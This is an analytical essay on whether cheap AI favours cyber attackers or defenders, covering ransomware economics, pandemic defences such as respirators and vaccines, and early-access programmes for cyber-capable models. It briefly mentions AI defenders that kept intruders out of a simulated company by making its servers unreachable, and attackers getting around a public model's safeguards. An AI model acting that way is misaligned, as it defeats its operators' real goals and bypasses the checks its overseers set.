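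Attackers can spread fixed costs too. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the criminal group CL0P used one exploit against more than 100 organizations in 2021. The exploit reportedly traded for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware, which helps victims of extortion, estimates that about a quarter of the organizations paid and that the group probably earned tens of millions.

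Whether growth helps the defender then depends on which side's costs include a larger fixed share. Suppose an attacker pays $300,000 for an exploit and $10 for each organization he uses it on. With 1,000 organizations, attacking each one costs $310 and protecting it costs $10,100, 33 times as much. With a million, attacking each one costs about $10 and protecting it costs $110, 11 times as much. The defenders still pay more, but growth has cut the ratio by two thirds.

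A shared defense can also fail for everyone at once, just as a stolen administrator's password can open every layer of a network. If attackers have a 1% chance per year of taking over the shared service and reaching all million customers, this adds 10,000 breaches a year on average, ten times the 1,000 that customers suffered before. In this example, the service is worth having only if that chance is below about 0.1%. The danger is real, since CL0P attacks widely used file-transfer and storage products, often without entering the victims' own networks.

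### Companies that do not respond

Garfinkel and Dafoe's results describe what happens when both sides invest more. Murphy and Stone argue that many companies won't, so for those companies it hardly matters whether growing investment on both sides favors attack or defense. In the simplest ratio formula, if the two sides start out even and only the attacker's spending rises tenfold, the attacker's chance of success goes from 50% to 91%.

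They call these companies "trailing-edge organizations" and contrast them with firms like Google, which look for flaws even in other companies' software. As evidence, they cite the previous year's edition of the British survey. Only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had trained staff in security in the past year.

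Such neglect may be a rational bet that no attacker will bother with the company. Murphy and Stone think this bet was often correct, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Neglect can also result from poor management. In 2017, attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. Years earlier, an audit had advised the company to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its systems, but it didn't do so in time. When a critical fix came out, its staff updated the systems they knew about but missed one old application, and the attackers got in through it two months later.

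The newest survey figures give their argument some support. Between August and December 2025, 34% of businesses had the two-week policy and 47% used two-factor authentication, while the share that trained staff was still 19%. Use of two-factor authentication rose substantially, including among the smallest businesses, where it went from 35% to 43%. But small businesses, the next size up, became less likely to assess their risks or have a formal security policy. *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes organizations' exposure to AI attacks to "tech on the cheap".

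The 34% figure probably makes companies look more careless than they are. A business whose computers update themselves overnight may have no written policy and still install every fix within days. Companies can therefore benefit from their suppliers' response without spending anything extra. This is the best reason to doubt that trailing-edge firms are as exposed as Murphy and Stone suggest. Murphy and Stone accept that better products will help these firms indirectly, but argue that much of the danger lies in old or custom-built software, forgotten machines and employees with too much access, which a supplier's update doesn't fix.

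They also doubt that companies can catch up quickly once attacks increase. Companies tend to spend more on security only after a breach, and modernizing old systems can take years. If many suffer breaches at once, they will compete for the same few specialists.

Part of the harm from a breach also falls on other people, so a company may spend too little on security even if it judges its own risk correctly. Murphy and Stone propose letting customers sue a company that loses their data if it had not followed reasonable security practices, with a legal minimum for what counts as reasonable. Varian's analysis supports this design. In the weakest-link case, making a company pay for every failure isn't enough in general to get the right effort from everyone, because a member who expects full compensation has little reason to take care. Holding members liable only if they fall below a set standard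 can give each of them a reason to meet it. Murphy and Stone concede that the threat of lawsuits may not change small companies much, and suggest subsidized security audits for them.

### What makes a small company worth attacking

An attack pays if the expected gain is larger than the cost. If an attempt costs k and succeeds with probability p, then

smallest worthwhile prize = k/p.

At a 1% success rate, an attacker who spends $1,000 per attempt needs a prize of at least $100,000 to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $10 per attempt, a prize of $1,000 is enough. Most businesses are small, so many that were never worth attacking would probably yield a prize between these two amounts.

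The size of the drop depends on the attacker's other costs. The table adds two of them, with invented amounts.

| Situation | Smallest prize at $1,000 per attempt | Smallest prize at $10 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% success | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| 5% success | $20,000 | $200 |
| 0.1% success | $1 million | $10,000 |
| 1% success, $5,000 to collect each prize | $105,000 | $6,000 |
| 1% success, expected punishment of $500 per attempt | $150,000 | $51,000 |

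In the last row, a hundredfold drop in the cost of an attempt lowers the smallest worthwhile prize only to about a third of its original size. Murphy and Stone expect AI to reduce the other costs too. It can sort stolen data, which is slow work for people, and it removes the habits and reused tools that investigators rely on to identify attackers. They acknowledge that investigators will develop new methods.

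Some specialists think that attackers hold back because too much damage may provoke a government. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint gets harder to maintain as more people become able to attack. Attackers also can't predict the damage. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which led to panic buying of gasoline across the American South, said it had not intended to cause such disruption.

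Defenders can make attacks unprofitable by lowering the success rate, but they have to lower it a lot to offset cheap attempts. If each attempt costs $10, the success rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.01% to bring the smallest worthwhile prize back to $100,000.

Organizations can also reduce what attackers earn, for example by keeping backups and refusing to pay. The security firm GuidePoint negotiates with ransomware gangs, which encrypt or steal data and demand money. According to Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026), half of its clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, and the average payment was $240,000. A year later, just under 21% paid, and the average was $321,000. The gangs' average income per case, including cases where the client paid nothing, therefore fell from $120,000 to about $66,000.

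At a 1% success rate, an attacker could afford up to $1,200 per attempt in the first year but only about $660 in the second. This drop would make attacks unprofitable for an attacker whose attempts cost $1,000 but hardly affect one whose attempts cost $10. These figures come from only 18 and 29 cases, and GuidePoint says its cases are more severe than most.

### Attacks in 2026

If cheap AI had already made small companies worth attacking, the number of attacks should have risen steeply. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (The Record, September 22) that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that no comparable rise in attacks had yet been observed. The same article quotes an official at the National Cyber Security Centre who expects AI-enabled attacks to grow, partly because defenders can't use AI as freely as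 attackers.

Ransomware figures published since then do show an increase. Gangs list victims on "leak sites", where they threaten to publish stolen data. The security company Check Point counted 2,830 listed victims from July to September, the most in any quarter so far, according to Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). GuidePoint counted 2,760. Coker's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks, 61% more than a year earlier. The three totals are close, but they rely largely on the gangs' own claims, so they only weakly confirm one another.

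A listing is weak evidence of a new attack. Victims have confirmed only 247 of Comparitech's 2,627 cases, and Pogorelec notes that one gang's large batch in July apparently consisted of older cases.

Listings can also rise because fewer victims pay, since gangs use the sites to pressure those who haven't. Suppose gangs list every victim who refuses to pay and nobody else. If the share who pay drops from 50% to 21%, as it did among GuidePoint's clients, 100 attacks produce 79 listings instead of 50. That is a 58% increase with no extra attacks, almost as large as the increase Comparitech found. The real effect is probably much smaller, because gangs often list victims before negotiations end and GuidePoint's clients are not typical.

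Listings were also growing quickly before 2026. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Chainalysis: claimed attacks rose by about 50% in 2025, while total payments fell by 8% to roughly $820 million. A further rise of 61% looks more like a continuation of that trend than a break from it. It is also smaller than the increase in recorded software flaws, which more than doubled in 2026, so Martin's statement may still hold.

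AI's share of the increase is unknown. Coker calls AI a possible explanation and mentions JadePuffer, a July campaign that researchers believe was the first ransomware attack run entirely by AI. In Palmer's *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (2026), an executive at the security firm NCC Group names both AI and political tensions as causes. NCC Group counted 1,073 victims in August, 10% more than in July, but a monthly total doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

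The growing number of gangs fits Murphy and Stone's prediction that AI will let more people attack. Check Point saw 117 gangs list victims in the third quarter, up from 91 in the second, and the ten largest accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. But gangs also split and change their names. Police disrupted the large gang LockBit in 2024, and researchers think some of its partners moved to rivals. Attackers also still risk punishment. Spanish and German authorities recently broke up the KillSec gang and arrested three people, including a 16-year-old.

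Activity appears to have stayed high in the newest count. Listings fell from 303 to 228 in the last full week of November, according to Focused Hunts' *Last Week in Threats* (2026). The lower figure is still slightly above Check Point's average of about 215 a week for the record third quarter, though the two counts use different methods and single weeks vary a lot.

None of these counts reliably captures attacks on small companies for small sums, because a business that quietly pays $1,000 is unlikely to appear on a leak site or hire a negotiator. The average ransom demand in Comparitech's data was $602,400, far above the $1,000 ransoms that cheap attacks could make worthwhile.

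The British survey is better suited to finding such cases because it uses a representative sample of businesses. The share reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. Even 1% is about 14,000 businesses, more than the roughly 11,000 that gangs worldwide would list in a year at the third quarter's pace. The survey may include failed attempts, and a percentage that small is imprecise, but many cases evidently don't appear on leak sites. The survey's interviews ended in December 2025, before most of the year's advances in AI, so it can't show whether small companies became more frequent targets in 2026.

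## Engineered pathogens and public health defenses

Someone who wants to break into a thousand companies has to attack each one, even if each extra attack costs very little. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so one release could harm people in many countries. Garfinkel and Dafoe named attacks with pathogens as a case for future work but did not model them. No pandemic is known to have been deliberate, so any model has to rely on natural outbreaks and on guesses about what attackers could do.

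More investment can give an attacker a wider choice of agents. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity program at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of scientists working on many kinds of biological weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. To protect a whole population, the defender can buy vaccines and drugs, which mostly work against one agent or a few close relatives, or respirators, clean indoor air and broad surveillance for new diseases, which work against almost any agent.

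### What each kind of defense costs

Suppose a vaccine or drug costs c to develop, and an attacker might use any of k agents. Preparing for all of them costs k × c. A general defense that costs F, whatever the agent, is cheaper when

k > F/c.

If c is $100 million and F is $2 billion, the general defense is cheaper once there are more than 20 agents.

When both sides invest more, the effect on vaccines also differs from the effect on general defenses. Suppose an attacker has 20 pathogens and the defender has vaccines against 15 of them. If both double their efforts, the attacker has 40 and the defender has vaccines against 30, so the number without a vaccine rises from five to ten. A general defense would cover the new pathogens at no extra cost.

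The funding needs of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, give a rough guide to c. In August 2026, CEPI needed $128 million in emergency funding to stay on schedule with its vaccines against Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus (Lurie and Kelland, 2026, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*). Getting one candidate through a first human trial can take up to $16.5 million, the sum announced in CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). The $128 million is a low estimate of c because it leaves out earlier research and the cost of vaccinating a large population.

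The best published figures for F concern reusable respirators, which are tight-fitting rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. *The four pillars*, an essay based on research by Adin Richards and Damon Binder, estimates that the United States could stockpile 30 million of them for less than $500 million, and that initial programs to detect any new pathogen early would cost less than about $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* prices the respirators at $20 to $40 each and counts about 50 million essential workers.

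Some workers can't wear these masks, for example because they have beards. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) reports a recommendation that powered respirators, which use a fan to supply filtered air, make up a tenth of government stockpiles. *The four pillars* lists these respirators at $600 to $2,500 each.

| General defense for the United States | Cost | Number of agents at which it breaks even, at $128 million per agent |
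|---|---|---|
| 30 million respirators | $0.5 billion | 4 |
| The same, plus ten years of early detection | $1.5 billion | 12 |
| 50 million respirators | $1–2 billion | 8–16 |
| 45 million respirators and 5 million powered ones | $3.9–14.3 billion | 31–112 |

In the last row, the powered respirators cost several times as much as all the others combined. A government that wants to protect every essential worker should therefore expect to pay far more than $500 million, unless it finds a cheaper option for workers who can't wear the standard mask.

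The table includes the cost of equipping each worker but not of vaccinating them, which makes general defenses look relatively more expensive than they are. If vaccination costs $20 per person, covering 50 million workers against one agent costs about $1.1 billion including development, and even the most expensive stockpile breaks even at 13 agents. But a defender who can produce vaccines quickly needs to make doses only for the agents that appear.

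Respirators also cost money to store and use. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that storing one costs an employer around $3 per worker a year. Walker and colleagues cite a cost of $30 to $180 per person for a year of use in a pandemic, which comes to $1.5 billion to $9 billion for 50 million workers. The figure they cite for disposable N95 masks is $62.50 to $392.50 per person. General defenses thus have a per-target cost too, but the defender doesn't have to pay it again for each new agent.

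### How quickly a vaccine can arrive

Britain authorized the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort that grew out of that pandemic, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days after a new threat is recognized. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concluded in January that this was not yet achievable in many areas.

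The Bundibugyo outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has since tested the goal. Researchers gave the first trial doses of new vaccines 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Lurie and Kelland, both of CEPI, call this speed unprecedented but acknowledge that it did not change the course of the epidemic. A hundred days after the emergency declaration, the virus still had no approved vaccine.

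By September 13 the country had more than 7,200 confirmed cases (CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026)). A trial of whether vaccines prevent the disease began on October 26, at first with a vaccine made for the related Ebola virus. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo was added to the trial on November 30, almost 200 days after the declaration, by which time there were over 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths (CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026)).

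Testing delayed the vaccine more than production did. The manufacturer has made about 620,000 doses, or some 50 per confirmed case, which could meet much of the need if health workers vaccinate mainly the contacts of infected people. Lurie and Kelland also describe case reporting and contact tracing as too weak to support an effective rollout. The case also shows how narrow a specific defense can be, since doctors had a licensed vaccine against one Ebola virus for years and still had nothing proven against a related one.

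A faster-spreading disease would leave much less time. If infections double every d days, one case becomes 2^(t/d) cases after t days. The table shows this number for the mission's 100 days and for 330 days, roughly the Covid-19 timeline.

| Infections double every | Infections after 100 days | Infections after 330 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | everyone | everyone |
| 5 days | about 1 million | everyone |
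| 10 days | about 1,000 | everyone |
| 20 days | 32 | about 93,000 |

Real epidemics slow down as people change their behavior or become immune, so these numbers are too high for the later stages. Slowing transmission and speeding up vaccines still work well together, because against the fastest disease in the table, even a vaccine that arrives on day 100 is too late unless something else slows the spread first.

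Investment in defenses against specific pathogens has been falling. Research funding for priority pathogens other than Covid-19 fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. Only three vaccine candidates advanced to a later stage of trials between the Secretariat's last two assessments. Funding for platform technologies, which developers can adapt to a new pathogen, rose by 21%. But in August 2025 the US government canceled 22 projects, worth up to $500 million in total, that used one such platform, mRNA.

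Platforms lie between the two kinds of defense because they turn part of c into a fixed cost. If a $1 billion platform cut the cost per agent from $128 million to $50 million, it would pay for itself after 13 agents. Platforms also save time. The Serum Institute of India, which already had experience with the technology behind one of the Bundibugyo vaccines, needed 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials.

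### Why attack might keep its advantage

Better technology may not help the side that has to find a cure. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, suggest that even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They don't test this, but it is plausible because a cure has to be safe as well as effective, and the defender then has to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. AI can speed up the design of a vaccine far more easily than it can speed up a trial, because researchers have to wait to see which participants get infected.

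Defenders also can't list every agent in advance. *The four pillars* argues that preparing for known threats one by one is a good approach to natural diseases but would fail against a determined adversary, who can choose an agent that isn't on the list or modify one that is. The attacker can keep adding new threats, much as a program's developers can keep adding new flaws.

The number of possible attackers could grow too. Esvelt wrote in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that, on current trends, within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information needed to cause a pandemic. If 30,000 people could do it, and each had a one in 100,000 chance per year of doing so, an attack would occur about every three years on average. Esvelt concluded that defenses must prevent nearly all infections.

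The main reason to expect fewer attacks is that a contagious agent may spread back to the attacker's own country. Snyder-Beattie considers this a strong argument against states using such weapons, but notes that the Soviet Union invested heavily in a contagious one anyway. The risk is less likely to deter individuals who don't care whom they harm.

In *Securing civilization against catastrophic pandemics*, Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues go further and argue that rapid vaccines and N95 masks would reliably fail against the worst pandemics. They describe one kind that frightens essential workers into staying home, so that basic services collapse, and another that infects most people before anyone notices it. They still think defense is possible, and recommend protective equipment that workers can trust, along with ventilation and germicidal lights. Their argument, like that of Pilz and colleagues,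 is mostly about the limits of defenses that already exist or that target a specific agent.

### How barriers could favor the defender

Snyder-Beattie contrasts biological weapons with nuclear weapons, which he thinks can get through defenses no matter how much the defender spends. He expects barriers to transmission to be affordable, at least for long enough to develop vaccines. Defenders don't need to identify the pathogen to use barriers, because any pathogen has to enter the body before it can cause harm.

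Public health defenses also don't have to be perfect, because an outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If that average, R, is below one, each initial infection leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, counting itself.

For example, suppose each case would normally infect three others, and some people always wear a respirator that blocks 99% of particles in both directions. If everyone mixes at random, the results are as follows.

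| Share of people who wear a respirator | People infected by each case | Total cases per initial infection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | a large epidemic |
| 50% | 1.5 | a large epidemic |
| 70% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Below the threshold, the attacker loses the advantage of an agent that spreads by itself. At 90% respirator use, an attacker who wants to infect a million people has to infect about 700,000 of them directly. Ten times as many releases would cause only ten times as many cases, and a modest increase in respirator use could offset much of that.

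Mask quality matters little here. If the masks blocked only 90% in each direction, each case would still infect about 0.92 others at 70% use, because most of the remaining spread is among people without masks. A better mask helps its wearer much more than it helps the population. A defender trying to stop an epidemic therefore gains more from persuading more people to wear masks than from buying the best model.

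An attacker could respond with a more contagious agent. If each case would normally infect 12 people, barriers would have to block 92% of transmission, up from 67%. *The four pillars* argues that contagiousness has a limit because people breathe out only so many particles. If the infected person and the person exposed both wear masks that block 99% of particles, only one in 10,000 gets through, which according to the essay might be enough even in the worst case. Nobody has tested that claim against such an agent, and it applies only to spread between people. The essay expresses less confidence about agents that persist in the environment.

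### Stockpiles, clean air and early detection

*The four pillars* proposes that essential workers wear respirators while everyone else stays at home. It cites estimates that protecting 12 million to 45 million workers would keep American infrastructure running. But in 2022 the national stockpile held only about 540 million N95 masks, enough to give 50 million workers one a day for less than 11 days. A simulation study, *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025), also found that vital sectors would need far more sufficiently protective respirators than American stockpiles hold.

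Reusable respirators would ease the shortage, since one can last for thousands of shifts, but published estimates of their shelf life differ. Snyder-Beattie says 20 years, while the Federation of American Scientists gives ten years for the masks and five for the filters. The shorter shelf lives would make a permanent stockpile considerably more expensive.

Whether people would wear respirators is harder to predict. In a 2021 survey, about half of healthcare workers preferred reusable or powered respirators to N95s, and the most common complaint was difficulty communicating. Snyder-Beattie thinks people would take more care with a deadlier disease than Covid-19, as they did with the related disease SARS. That expectation is reasonable for a disease that is visibly killing people, but not for one that spreads for months before anyone knows it is dangerous.

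Cleaning indoor air doesn't require people to wear anything, but there is less evidence about its cost and effectiveness. One proposal is to fill buildings with low levels of triethylene glycol, a vapor that appears to kill pathogens and to be safe to breathe. The United States already makes enough each year to treat all its industrial floor space continuously, according to *The four pillars*, which also calls for more studies of safety and effectiveness. Filters and ultraviolet lamps are alternatives, but all three methods need equipment in each building. At an assumed $1,000 per building, equipping a million buildings would cost $1 billion, twice the essay's budget for respirators.

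Barriers also work only if people know when to use them. The essay's goal for early detection is to recognize any new pathogen by the time it has infected 0.1% of the world's population, or about 8 million people. If infections double every three days, half the world would be infected about 27 days later, which is only a third of the time it took to reach the first trial doses against Bundibugyo. Detecting the pathogen at a tenth of that prevalence would gain just ten more days. Against a fast-spreading pathogen, early detection is therefore mainly useful for getting people to wear respirators, and much less useful for preparing a vaccine.

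### Whether the four conditions hold

The four conditions that guarantee offensive-then-defensive scaling don't hold equally well for the two kinds of defense. For vaccines and drugs, each possible agent is a point on the attack surface. Gap exploitation and aggregative success probably hold, since some agents have no vaccine and one of them could be enough to cause a pandemic. Saturation is the condition most likely to fail, because the defender can't cover every agent while the attacker keeps adding new ones. Local defense superiority is also doubtful if an attacker can alter an agent to evade the vaccine. If either condition fails, attack could keep gaining indefinitely as both sides invest more.

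For barriers such as masks, the points to defend are the people a pathogen might infect. Their number is finite, so saturation is possible, but no country has come close to it, and people have to take off their masks to eat and sleep.

Whether defense has the advantage locally depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose an unprotected worker has a 5% chance of infection each day. A respirator that blocks 99% of particles lowers the daily chance to about 0.05%, which still adds up to about 7% over 150 days. If the infected people around the worker also wear respirators, the 150-day chance drops to less than 0.1%. Laboratory measurements of filters support the 99% figure, but not the assumption that millions of people will wear respirators correctly for months.

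The gap exploitation condition clearly holds at today's level of preparation. Whether the aggregative success condition holds depends on the attacker's aim. A few infections may be enough for a terrorist who wants to cause fear, but they do little for an attacker who wants a pandemic if barriers keep each case from infecting more than one other person. In that case, aggregative success fails in the defender's favor, and barriers could defeat the attack well before they protect everyone.

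The case for an eventual defensive advantage therefore depends on barriers such as respirators and air cleaning. The main uncertainty is whether whole populations can use them to cut transmission enough and keep it low. Governments could learn a lot about this without an attack by supplying these barriers to some towns or workplaces during a bad flu season and comparing infection rates there with those elsewhere.

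## Early access to AI and other assets held by states and established firms

A defender that uses AI to design a vaccine still needs trial sites, factories and public trust. These are complementary assets, the things besides AI that a side needs to use AI successfully in attack or defense. In computer security, they include source code, skilled staff and legal authority. Attackers and defenders hold different assets, so the same drop in the price of AI can help one side much more than the other.

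### How much cheaper AI helps each side

Suppose a side's effective effort depends on how much AI it uses and on K, which stands for everything else it needs:

effective effort = AI^a × K^(1 − a).

Economists use the same formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, to describe how labor and machinery combine in production. The exponent a is between 0 and 1, and it is higher when effort responds more strongly to extra AI. If the price of AI falls by a factor of 100, a side that keeps spending the same amount gets 100 times as much AI. With K fixed, that side's effort grows by a factor of 100^a, which is about 40 if a is 0.8 and about 6 if a is 0.4.

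In the table, the attacker has an exponent of 0.8 and the defender 0.4, and the two sides start out even. The attacker's chance of success is its share of their total effort, as in the simplest ratio formula.

| Drop in the price of AI | Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10-fold | 6.3 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 100-fold | 40 | 6.3 | 86% |
| 1,000-fold | 251 | 16 | 94% |

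To stay even after a hundredfold drop, the defender would need about 22 times as much K. If the exponents are swapped, the attacker's chance of success falls to 14% instead of rising to 86%. The exponents are invented, but the example shows that two sides can spend the same amount on the same AI and still end up with very different chances of success.

This formula lets a side make up for a shortage of K by using enough AI. In the strictest case it can't, because the scarcer input sets the limit:

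effective effort = min(AI, K).

For example, suppose a company's AI can find 40 flaws a month and its engineers can repair 50, so the company repairs all 40. If AI becomes 100 times cheaper, the company can find 4,000 flaws a month but repair only 50, which is 25% more than before. Using more AI to find flaws would not increase repairs any further. Now suppose an attacker's AI writes 40 exploits a month and the attacker has the staff and servers to use 1,000. The same drop in price lets the attacker use 1,000 exploits a month, 25 times as many as before.

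Software repair in 2026 has been closer to the strict case. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking, disclosing and repairing flaws as the new bottleneck, which fits the backlog in the company's public ledger. But many of Anthropic's partners also use AI to write repairs, so AI may soon do some of what counts as K today.

### What each side holds

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attack and nine that it favors defense, and concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others. Many of the 18 arguments concern assets that only one side has.

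| Holder | Main assets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Software makers | Source code, the right to change it, a channel for sending updates | Updates must not break customers' systems |
| States | Intelligence, computing power, powers of arrest, authority to enter rivals' networks | Bureaucracy, risk of escalation, dependence on private AI companies |
| Large companies | Security teams on duty day and night, a full view of their own networks | Old systems, internal approvals |
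| Criminals | No need for approval, no cost from breaking a victim's systems | Risk of arrest, no automatic access to the target |
| Small organizations | Control over their own systems | Little money, few specialists |

Exclusive access to source code is less of an advantage than it used to be, because AI can increasingly find flaws in finished programs without it. The right to change a program and the channel for updating it are harder to replace. An outsider who finds a flaw in Windows can report it or exploit it, but only Microsoft can remove it from Windows.

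### Why defenders find AI harder to use

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. He started from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack is always a technical problem and defense always a political one.

As Martin summarizes the argument, an attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't, while defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Without that oversight, AI defenders may act like those that kept every intruder out of a simulated company by making its servers unreachable.

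Delays from meetings and approvals matter more as technical work gets faster. Suppose an attack takes ten hours of technical work, and the response takes the same amount plus ten hours of meetings and approvals. The defender then needs twice as long as the attacker. If AI makes the technical work 100 times faster for both, the attack takes six minutes and the response takes ten hours and six minutes, about 100 times as long.

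Only the owner of a program can remove a flaw everywhere at once. An attacker with a browser exploit still has to lure each victim to a harmful page. The browser's maker can spend days approving a fix and then send it to 200 million people, making the exploit useless against everyone who installs it. A slow fix that protects all users may be worth more than thousands of fast attacks that each hit one target.

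Both arguments can be right because they concern different defenders. Chismon was writing about live networks, where nobody can be sure what a change will break. A software maker can try a fix on a test copy first, and Mozilla's search system gives its AI the same clear signal an attacker gets, a test that triggers the flaw. AI should therefore help software makers more than network operators. The maxim also understates the difficulty of attack, since criminals have to collect ransoms and avoid arrest, which are not purely technical problems.

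Chismon suggests that defenders start now with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports, and the NCSC has published a framework for judging riskier ones by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, a company could let AI disconnect a single laptop, which staff can reconnect in minutes, long before letting it rewrite a hospital's firewall rules. Chismon also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defense safe enough to rely on.

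### Who got the strongest models first

AI companies can add to defenders' advantages by giving them a new model before anyone else gets it. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this in 2026.

| 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations |
| May | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations, and the US government later suspends access to Anthropic's newer models |
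| August | OpenAI introduces two levels of access for approved defenders |
| September | OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidized access |
| November | OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations |

Anthropic's Project Glasswing program began with companies whose products billions of people use. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

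The June expansion added power, water and healthcare organizations, and companies whose software many others rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that the new members included Samsung and NATO.

This choice of partners makes sense if a few large software makers can protect everyone else through their updates. It helps much less with organizations whose problem is their own passwords or old equipment. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 do, 200 partners would be 0.1% of them.

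Early access also depends on governments. In June the US government used an export control directive to suspend access to two of Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations with the government's approval. A defender that relies on such a model for its security can suddenly lose access because of a decision it had no part in.

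Fable 5.2, the version for the general public, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but adds safeguards that block or limit what it will do in risky areas. The head start over an attacker without access to Mythos therefore lasts until he can get around those safeguards or find an equally good model.

OpenAI's Daybreak program has a lower access level called Blue for everyday defensive work and a higher one called Red for tasks such as writing exploits to test a system. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced requests of this kind with ordinary access and 2% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95%.

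Most of this difference comes from what the models refuse to do. The specialized model did better on one test of writing exploits, but the ordinary one did better on another under standard conditions. A defender without Red access may have a model that is nearly as capable but refuses to help. An attacker can run an open-weight model on his own computers without anyone's approval.

OpenAI objected to the idea that it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", according to CyberScoop. Any approval process does this to some extent, however, and as OpenAI's models became stronger, fewer people could use them without restrictions. In August the company offered both the Blue and Red access levels to approved individuals. By late November, according to OpenAI, individuals could apply only for Blue, and even organizations that already had Red needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

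### Why a head start exists and why it ends

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper AI development. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance over time. Both follow from writing performance as a function of investment,

performance = f(investment),

where f rises each year as chips and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is the access effect. Anyone who still spent $1,000 in 2021 could train something better, which is the performance effect.

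Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on training and a smaller group spends $10 million. If efficiency improves 100-fold, the smaller group can build what the leader could build before. But the leader's $1 billion now buys training that would have cost $100 billion. Dangerous abilities therefore appear first at the leading companies and spread to others later, when the leaders have stronger models. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use this interval to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

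The leader's advantage shrinks if better performance stops being useful. If an attacker needs only a model that can exploit a known flaw in an old server, a defender's better model helps only if someone uses it to repair or replace the server first.

Pilz and colleagues cite rates at which hardware performance per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubles every nine months. At those rates, a combined 100-fold improvement takes about three and a half years. Attackers don't have to wait that long, because some developers with large budgets release open-weight models, which others can run without paying to train them.

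### How quickly open-weight models caught up

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months.

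Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a 45-fold drop. However, DeepSeek's model did worse on the longer attacks.

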